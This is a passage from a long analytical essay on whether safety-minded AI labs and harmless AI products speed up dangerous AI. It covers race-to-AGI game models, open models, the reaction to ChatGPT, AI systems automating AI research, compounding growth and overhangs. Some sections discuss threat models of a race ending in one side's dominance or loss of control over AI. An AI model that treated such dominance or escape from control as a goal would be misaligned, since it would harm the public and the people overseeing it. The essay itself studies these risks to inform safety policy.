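Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Each player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5. For any prize in between, they rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D is 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 but the upper one rises to 262.5, so the region widens as D increases.

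Players who care about safety do even worse. A player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. If it puts those at 80 and 70 per cent, this is worth 10 in the example, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. This incentive to race grows with the player's fear of a catastrophe. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI.

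The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys straight away. In Tan's formula, alignment is more likely the longer the players spend on research, so both would be safer if both waited, but neither can make the other wait. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a more hopeful result in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins and his describes the choice during one. If he is right, avoiding a race is much easier than stopping one, and a harmless AI that starts a race does more damage than one that joins it.

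### Whether open models weaken the incentive

Tan's model also suggests that the spread of technology can weaken the incentive to race. If the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize instead of nothing, the player in the example prefers to lead only when the prize exceeds 62.5, which is also the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile, so the suicide region disappears. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* similarly argues that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's weights, winning is less valuable and losing is less harmful, so better security gives states more reason to race. Premises 2 and 3 therefore work against each other to some extent.

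*How do open AI models affect incentive to race* (Taylor, 2024) applies the same idea to commerce. Suppose one company sells access to a closed model while anyone can use the best open model for free. Customers will pay the company only for the difference in value between the two. If the open model is worth $2 a day to a customer and the company's model is worth $5, the company can charge $3. Suppose the company is now deciding whether to train a new model worth $8.

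Over 100 days, each customer brings in $300 with the current model and $600 with the new one, so the upgrade is worth $300. If the open model were worth $4 instead of $2, the company would earn less either way ($100 or $400), but the upgrade would still be worth $300. Things change if an open model is going to overtake the company's current one. Suppose an open model worth $7 appears after 50 days. The current model then earns $150 and nothing more, while the new one earns $300 in the first half and $50 in the second. The upgrade is now worth only $200, and if training it costs $250 per customer, the company won't do it. Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. (The dollar amounts are invented; Taylor's argument uses algebra.)

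Several commenters disputed this. One described two developers of open models, Alice and Bob. Alice would prefer AI to progress slowly, but she also wants to have the best open model, for prestige or future market share. When Bob releases a better one, she brings her next release forward. Taylor's model leaves this out because the closed company is the only developer in it that competes for profit.

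Another commenter thought that open models might weaken companies' incentives to race but strengthen those of governments. A government that thought it was too far behind to catch up might reconsider if its researchers could learn from a nearly state-of-the-art open model, and it wouldn't care much that the model had made AI less profitable. A third pointed out that start-up founders are unusually confident, so thin profits may take a long time to discourage them, and in the meantime they work faster to stay ahead.

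The argument's most serious omission, which Taylor lists, is that open models also make closed models easier to train. They reduce both the reward for a new model and its cost, but the argument covers only the reward. So far, the smaller reward does not seem to have stopped any leading developer. The largest training runs kept growing through 2025 even though open models were only months behind.

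In *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), teams decide whether to open their models, and each wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor, or as little behind, as possible. A team that opens its model gains outside contributions and a better reputation among recruits, but its competitors can use the model too. Suppose the leader stands at 10 and a laggard at 6, and that opening the laggard's model would add 2 to its own position and 1 to the leader's. The laggard opens its model because doing so narrows the gap from 4 to 3.

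A leader learns little from a weaker model, so teams that are far behind have the most reason to release theirs openly. This fits the pattern that the strongest open models come from companies behind the frontier. One project's success could therefore speed up the whole field, since a leader that pulls ahead gives the teams behind it a reason to publish, and everyone, including the leader, then moves forward. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress and do not model safety, whereas the differential technology argument treats faster progress for everyone as the problem.

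### Laboratories founded for safety

In the models, the set of competitors is fixed, so evidence about entrants has to come from history. The founders of three leading laboratories said they were concerned about safety. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Legg told an interviewer the following year that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to AI safety and research.

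In these cases, worry about safety became a reason to build AI. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had considered part of the differential technology argument. In an early message quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe one. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AI, but he thought sharing was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

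Nielsen has claimed more broadly that warnings about AI attracted people to building it, in remarks collected in Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*. He said that many of the most talented people he knew working on AGI had become interested partly through safety arguments. He thought this had probably sped up progress meaningfully and, as far as he could tell, had done little to make the systems safer. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy reported Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of such concerns was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this view but said the people involved had not grappled with it much.

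Nielsen's evidence is what people he knows have said about why they chose their careers. Some of them would surely have gone into AI without hearing about its dangers, because the field was exciting and increasingly well paid. At least one piece of evidence is more direct. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. An organisation that existed to warn about AI therefore helped one of the most successful AI companies find funding.

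Somebody would probably have tried to build AGI even if OpenAI had never existed. Many of OpenAI's founders were already working on AI, including Sutskever, who left a research job at Google to join. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, while working on machine translation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries by 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 never came near the frontier, so the count doesn't show that anyone else would have spent as much as OpenAI did, or as early.

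Safety advocacy probably changed who led the field and may have brought some advances forward. The case is strongest for OpenAI. Its founders cited Google's lead as a reason for starting it, and it later showed how much language models could improve by being made larger. Anthropic's founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI if they had stayed, so their departure created a new competitor but added fewer researchers to the field than founding a company usually does.

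### The reaction to ChatGPT

ChatGPT comes closest to a direct test of premise 3, because it was a harmless AI by the definition used here and was very successful. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI, and in February Google and Microsoft presented their own chatbots within a day of each other. The Chinese company Baidu presented one in March, and Musk set up xAI the same month. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

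This sequence is good evidence that ChatGPT made established companies work faster. Google's alarm was a reaction to that product in particular, and a company that large does not normally reorganise its research in five months. There is weaker evidence that ChatGPT gave anyone an ability they lacked. Google had demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, by August 2022.

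Most of the models released in early 2023 therefore already existed, or nearly did, before the race that supposedly produced them. ChatGPT changed when they were released and, more importantly for later systems, how much money investors and managers were willing to spend.

ChatGPT's effect on the number of competitors is harder to judge. xAI is the clearest new entrant, and Tan notes that Musk presented it as a correction to the perceived misalignment of OpenAI's and Google's systems. But Musk had already helped found OpenAI and had left its board in 2018, so he might have started another laboratory even without ChatGPT.

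There were also signs of haste. In its first weeks, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users, and the company had to limit the length of conversations. A developer in less of a hurry might have caught this in testing, though long conversations with the public reveal faults that testers miss.

### The case for racing and the case against

If a race is coming anyway, a safety-minded project may seem to do more good by winning it than by staying out. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reconstructs this argument, which is usually made on behalf of the United States, and then criticizes it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who this is, and that a rival is racing or will race. Its supporters add that aligned AGI would bring large benefits, which are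 better sooner, and that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study. They also argue that AI may begin to speed up AI research, quickly turning a small lead into a large one.

Under these assumptions, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one side's payoffs, first as the racers see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them. Only the order of the numbers matters.

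| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer that neither raced. The revision from 2 to 1 reflects the dangers of a mutual race. Some of these dangers, such as a breakdown of nuclear deterrence, have nothing to do with misalignment, and a race leaves too little time for laws and treaties against them. If AI develops twice as fast, alignment researchers also have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it, which weakens the argument that they need advanced systems quickly.

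The revision from 4 to 3 reflects doubts that winning the race would bring dominance. A small lead may not be enough, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because in the revised table racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They argue that a country which races convinces its rivals that they must race too, so believing there is a race can create one. This is premise 3 applied to states, and anyone who uses it to argue against racing must also accept it as an argument against conspicuous success.

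Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, divide the dangers of a race into losing it, setting off a war and losing control of the AI. They also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. His argument is attractive and agrees with Armstrong's model, in which the leader's margin determines how much it can give up for safety. But it requires a government that wants to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. It also requires China not to go to war to prevent American superintelligence.

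They doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If they are right, the huge success of American models since 2022 has not yet drawn the Chinese state into an all-out race, though it has clearly stimulated Chinese companies. They warn that talk of a race could still persuade China to join one.

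*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what happens after somebody wins. In the outcome it considers likely, the first AGI shows every other country that AGI can be built, and they start their own projects while they still can. The winner has a year or two of supremacy and no agreed plan for using it. The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, which continued after it had become obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious atomic bomb projects.

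The Soviet Union had started its own atomic project during the Second World War, with help from spies, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. American success made an existing competitor work much faster, as ChatGPT's did with Google.

People may also race when racing doesn't benefit them. AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI developers to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The fact that developers are racing therefore doesn't show that they gain from it. This hardly matters for premise 3, since a mistaken race speeds up the next system just as much as a rational one.

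### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also tried to keep the last stage of AGI development from becoming a race without time for precautions. It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

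Armstrong's model shows why this promise could help. In the example with capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1, the leader could give up only 0.1 for safety without losing its lead. If the second team stopped competing, the leader could give up 0.4, even if the second team gave it no help. But if the third team had 1.39, the promise would achieve almost nothing unless that team made it too. The promise also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and OpenAI isn't impartial, because it has a great deal to lose by stopping.

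OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a way to avoid a late race. The company's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported the omission as the end of the promise. However, OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the promise, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026, so the promise's status is unclear.

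Events have partly tested it. By February 2026 Anthropic, whose founding purposes included safety, was level with OpenAI on general benchmarks, and the two went on competing. OpenAI could reply that neither was close enough to AGI, or that no company needs to stand aside for an equal. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September Altman was calling for the whole industry to put competition aside for safety. In November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Such an agreement would at least not depend on one company's opinion of another.

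Even a promise that everybody kept would take effect only when AGI was perhaps two years away. It could prevent carelessness in those last years, but by then competition would already have drawn in other projects and sped up their work.

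## How far an early advance brings later systems forward

A project that starts today has better chips, algorithms and tools than one that started in 2022, even if it has no competitors. Premise 4 is that a harmless AI adds to this baseline, and premise 5 is that dangerous AI therefore comes sooner. Showing that the baseline is rising is easy, but estimating how many months sooner any one advance brings dangerous AI is much harder, and people who agree about the baseline have given very different estimates.

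### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, trace AI progress to more computing power and better software. Developers get more computing power by spending more, or when hardware research lets them buy more for the same money. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly rambling text. Software covers nearly everything besides computing power, including a model's design, its training, the data and the programs built around it.

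Better software gives the same result with less computation. By 2017, the best image-recognition programs needed one eighteenth of the computation that equally good programs needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

Training efficiency seems to have improved faster for language models. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with less than a sixth of the training computation. Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations, so cheaper chips can't explain the difference. If better algorithms and data account for all of it, efficiency doubled at least once every eight months or so. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have saved some effort by training on other models' outputs, which would be a case of spread.

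OpenAI published a longer record in November 2026. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining, and later learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how poorly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the model's probability for the piece that came next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that anyone who wants to understand the course of AI should follow progress on this kind of prediction.

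According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

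*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that much of the jump was delayed progress rather than a sudden acceleration in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model it finished around March 2026 brought together two years of research. If gw is right, OpenAI would otherwise have made much of this progress in 2024 and 2025. Averaged from late 2022 to late 2026, the fall in METR's two lines is nearly 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate rather than seven times it.

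Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the jump.

The loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that the loss doesn't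 depend on reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and late 2025, but its models improved a great deal, so one part of the baseline can stall without holding back the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time these "reasoning" models appeared. The exception was a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not focused on training models for those conditions.

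### AI systems that do AI research

Until recently, a harmless AI could raise the baseline mainly through what people learned and built while making it. Now the system itself does some of the research on its successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the share at under 1 per cent in February 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects and save little time if everyone still had to wait for the other three quarters.

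METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more access than outsiders normally get, gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that some of what it has learned would raise its competitors' baseline if it got out.

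Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working if overall progress has doubled:

1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
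3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so after some months of faster progress they need still more labour to keep it up. Cotra guesses about ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but the difference between helping researchers and speeding up progress matters for premise 5. Even a tenfold increase in research labour would only double the speed of progress, so the researchers' speed-up greatly overstates how much sooner the next system arrives.

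The doubling may have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later, but the group of leading models did not double its pace a second time. Anthropic's speedup may therefore have come from the same reinforcement learning gains, which it got later than OpenAI. This suspicion seems reasonable, but outsiders can't settle it because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

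Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. More labour has already brought a large speed-up without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, but that shortage could still come later.

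*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) noted that AI generated half of Google's new code, but nobody could say how much faster this made research, because benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue. The paper proposes that companies compare people's work with and without AI, survey their staff, record how researchers spend their time, and track safety and capabilities research separately. Safety is harder to measure than capabilities, so AI may speed up safety research less. If so, a harmless AI that helps both kinds of research would still leave safety further behind.

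### The dispute over compounding

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* in February 2023. The post argues that progress often looks exponential for a long time, so a small push early can have a large effect later. In its graph, a slight early increase in progress makes the first "lethal" AGI arrive much sooner.

A critic in the post's comment thread, who had worked on alignment at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and at DeepMind, replied that the "small increase" in the graph was equivalent to a third to a half of the time left. If capabilities double every year and the danger is ten years away, an advance of that size would multiply capabilities by a factor of between 10 and 32 at once. The critic thought this would take something like a method for getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power.

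The critic also wrote down the equation for exponential growth, dC/dt = kC, where C is the level of capabilities and k sets the speed. Suppose C doubles every year and somebody adds a one-off gain of 10 per cent. The field would have needed log₂(1.1) = 0.1375 years, or about 1.65 months, to make that gain by itself. Growth then continues at the same rate, so every later milestone comes about 1.65 months early, whether the gain comes ten years before the danger or two.

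A defender of the post replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment today, and that investment grows by 20 per cent a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. The critic asked why anyone should measure progress in dollars, and why a discovery should be worth the same sum now as later.

An example shows the source of the disagreement. Suppose total investment is $20 billion and grows by 20 per cent a year. An extra $2 billion puts it 6.3 months ahead. Ten years later, the extra has grown to $12.4 billion and the total without it to $124 billion, so investment is still 6.3 months ahead. If the extra $2 billion arrives only after the ten years, it adds just 1.6 per cent and puts investment about one month ahead.

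An early discovery saves more time than a later one if its benefit is a fixed amount whenever it comes, but the same time if its benefit is a fixed percentage. A percentage is usually the more natural assumption for algorithms, since a better algorithm reduces the computation needed by some factor.

The critic's point also applies to growth that isn't exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level the field has reached. A one-off gain then saves the time the field would otherwise have needed to make it.

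### Growth that speeds up

Another commenter conceded that the exponential model did not support the graph but thought faster-than-exponential growth might. The simplest version is dC/dt = kC^(1+e). If e is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and C becomes infinite at a definite date, though in reality the model would fail before then. The time left until that date is 1/(ekC^e), so raising C by 10 per cent divides the time left by 1.1^e. With e = 0.5, this cuts it by about 4.7 per cent, which is 5.6 months if ten years remain and 1.1 months if two remain.

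Early gains save more time in this model, but only because the field moves more slowly at first. With ten years left, the field would have taken 5.6 months to improve by 10 per cent without help.

We can use Eth and Davidson's analysis to gauge how large e might be once AI does all the research. They estimate m, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort is proportional to the efficiency of the AI systems doing the research, the equation above follows, with e = 1 − 1/m. When m is 1, e is 0 and growth is exponential. When m is 2, e is 0.5. Eth and Davidson conclude from past data that m is probably above 1, so progress could keep speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge that limited computing power and the months needed to train each new system would slow progress.

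Some advances change the speed of progress as well as the level. Suppose growth is exponential and an advance makes the growth rate itself 10 per cent higher for good. The time left then falls by about 9 per cent, whatever the level:

| What rises by 10 per cent | Time saved with ten years left | Time saved with two years left |
|---|---|---|
| Level, with exponential growth | 1.65 months | 1.65 months |
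| Level, with faster-than-exponential growth (e = 0.5) | 5.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Growth rate, permanently | 10.9 months | 2.2 months |

Conjecture's concern is strongest in the last row. A one-time improvement to models may save a few weeks, but a product that permanently brings money and people into the field raises the growth rate, as does a tool that makes every researcher faster. For this reason, the investment that followed ChatGPT probably matters more than anything other developers learned from the product.

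Reinforcement learning may have brought a one-off gain. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length used to double every seven months, but it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing power as pretraining, and that the extra speed would end once it caught up. A trend that runs at double speed for ten months stays ten months ahead afterwards. The post forecasts a permanent shift of less than a year if the extra speed ends soon.

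### Progress that waits for chips

An early advance may not bring a later system forward if that system's timing depends on something the advance doesn't speed up. Suppose a dangerous system requires a data centre that will open in 2030. A better algorithm in 2027 won't make the system arrive sooner if developers would have had a good enough algorithm by 2030 anyway.

Some algorithms are also of little use until larger computers arrive. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Discovering it early brings a gain of only about 10 per cent until somebody can afford the large run. Davidson thinks such algorithms would slow an intelligence explosion only slightly, because companies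 probably measure their algorithms every few months at whatever scale they have reached.

Small gains still bring the dangerous system forward on average, even when the field has to wait for chips. Suppose computing power quadruples in a single step every two years, and nothing else improves. In about 93 cases out of 100, an extra 10 per cent from better algorithms makes no difference, because the field still has to wait for the same chips. In the other 7, the field was only just short of what the dangerous system requires, and the gain brings that system forward by two years. The average is again 1.65 months, if the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps on a logarithmic scale. So a team that can't tell how close the field is to the requirement can't dismiss its own contribution on the grounds that everyone is waiting for hardware.

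### Advances that others would have made

Premise 5 also depends on replaceability. Suppose a safety group finds a better training method that others would have found r months later. Without the group, the field would by then have known everything the group knew at the start, and would also have made r months of ordinary progress. The group's discovery therefore puts the field at most r months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

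The limit is approximate, since an early discovery may also attract competitors who would otherwise have stayed away. In the exponential example, if others would have made a 10 per cent gain three weeks later, making it early brings danger forward by three weeks at most. If they would have needed two years, it brings danger forward by only 1.65 months, which is how long progress at the example's usual rate takes to produce a 10 per cent gain.

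The Conjecture post answers the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had applied this reasoning to training on human feedback. Christiano expected accidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed anything up. The post replies that AI research was not an efficient market before ChatGPT, because few people worked at the cutting edge and an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not occur to anyone else for years.

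Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to use it. The critic asked why Conjecture believed that this gap had slowed progress "drastically", and got no answer in the thread. The example does show that r can be as long as a few years.

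For a whole model at today's frontier, r may be only weeks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reached nearly the same level within days of one another. Methods can take longer to reach other companies. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, Anthropic took about a year to match OpenAI's gain from it, even though the public could already buy access to OpenAI's reasoning models. Without that example, Anthropic might have taken longer. Competition since 2022 has probably shortened r for most advances, which makes Christiano's reply stronger now than when Conjecture criticized it.

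Another objection in the post is that the small effects add up if every alignment researcher reasons this way. Suppose ten safety groups are approaching the same discovery about a month apart, and the rest of the field is a year behind the last of them. Each group can correctly say that its own work speeds up the discovery by only a month, but together they speed it up by well over a year. Anyone setting policy for safety research in general should therefore ask what people outside it would have done.

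The critic also argued that replaceability shows only that the harm from an advance is small. Someone who relies on this argument still needs another reason to do the work, so it can't justify work whose sole purpose is to make AI more capable.

Simulations of deliberate delays suggest that a single change may matter little now. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks in November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

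A delay that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the same forecasting model, in which a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

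If the forecasting model is as accurate for speedups as for delays, finishing one training run six weeks early would also bring dangerous systems forward by only days. Both studies rely on the same model, so they are not independent evidence. They also leave out the competitors and investment that an impressive early release might attract. One ordinary advance by a safety team in 2026 seems more likely to bring dangerous systems forward by days or weeks than by years.

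### Overhangs

An overhang is unused potential, such as idle chips or undiscovered abilities in an existing model. Christiano argued that if safety researchers avoid work that reveals such abilities, people will underestimate AI for longer. Progress would then be slower now, but faster and more abrupt later, once people realize their mistake. An advance today may therefore slow later progress, because it uses up a gain that others would have made anyway.

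Suppose that revealing a hidden ability puts AI a year ahead today, but half of that lead is later lost because building chips, hiring people and developing products takes time. Dangerous systems then arrive six months early instead of twelve, and progress is slower just before they arrive. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how much more people can do with time close to the danger than with time now.

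The Conjecture post answered that removing an overhang also speeds up progress, because there is no clear difference between removing one and discovering new capabilities. The critic replied that this was Christiano's point, since removing an overhang means finding the capabilities sooner. Everyone in the debate thought faster progress had drawbacks, but they disagreed about how much a smaller overhang makes up for them.

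The commenter who had raised faster-than-exponential growth described two opposite cases. In the first, the overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, and removing it is obviously bad. In the second, everybody knows that AGI is exactly ten years away, and a button makes five years of research happen immediately, followed by five years with no progress. Research then resumes on its original schedule. AGI still arrives in year 10, but people have had five extra years to study and adapt to the more advanced systems.

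Real cases fall somewhere in between. The commenter argued that removing an overhang is clearly good only under these conditions:

- Somebody will almost certainly remove it sooner or later.
- Impressive demonstrations don't cause anyone to spend more on AI earlier.
- The extra time people have with the new abilities doesn't lead them to further discoveries.
- The overhang isn't the only remaining obstacle to AGI.

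ChatGPT shows how hard the second condition is to meet. OpenAI built it by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a simple interface, so it largely revealed abilities that already existed. It drew public and government attention to AI earlier, as the overhang argument would predict, but it also helped set off a wave of investment.

The commenter first concluded that it is prudent to leave an overhang alone unless these conditions hold. The critic objected that this ignored the benefits. The commenter then made the weaker claim that the time lost by removing an overhang usually outweighs the gains, and that proposals to remove one deserve extra scrutiny. The critic still wanted an argument for this claim rather than a higher burden of proof for such proposals.

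OpenAI's recent record may contain an overhang. If gw's explanation is right, the company accumulated ideas and computing power for two years while it struggled to use them in pretraining, then released the gains within months. This is the pattern of slow, then sudden progress that Christiano described. But it doesn't show that the sudden progress made up for all the lost time, because nobody knows how capable OpenAI's models would be by now if pretraining had gone smoothly.

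The same question has come up over Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits for perplexity and cross each one only when they understand and can monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. These algorithms could leak or be stolen, and a company that broke the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. Other ways of slowing down have similar problems. Companies that move chips away from capabilities research can move them back, and companies that avoid using a new model for research can start using it at any moment.

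Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after a pause outweighs the time the pause gained. If a one-year pause ends with a burst of progress that recovers eight months, dangerous systems still arrive four months later, although people then have less time to react to each new system. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that less unused progress builds up during the pause.

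## Whether safety research has made AI more capable

How much time an advance saves matters to the differential technology argument only if safety researchers make such advances. The best-known candidates are training on human feedback, step-by-step prompting, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and tests of dangerous abilities. They have improved AI's capabilities by very different amounts, and step-by-step prompting did not begin as safety research.

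### The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe two ways a researcher might raise a model's score on a measure of safety. One method raises only that score, while the other raises it by making the model better at everything. They call the general improvement from the second method a capabilities externality. They say it can help or harm safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. A safety score raised this way therefore doesn't show that the model is safer overall.

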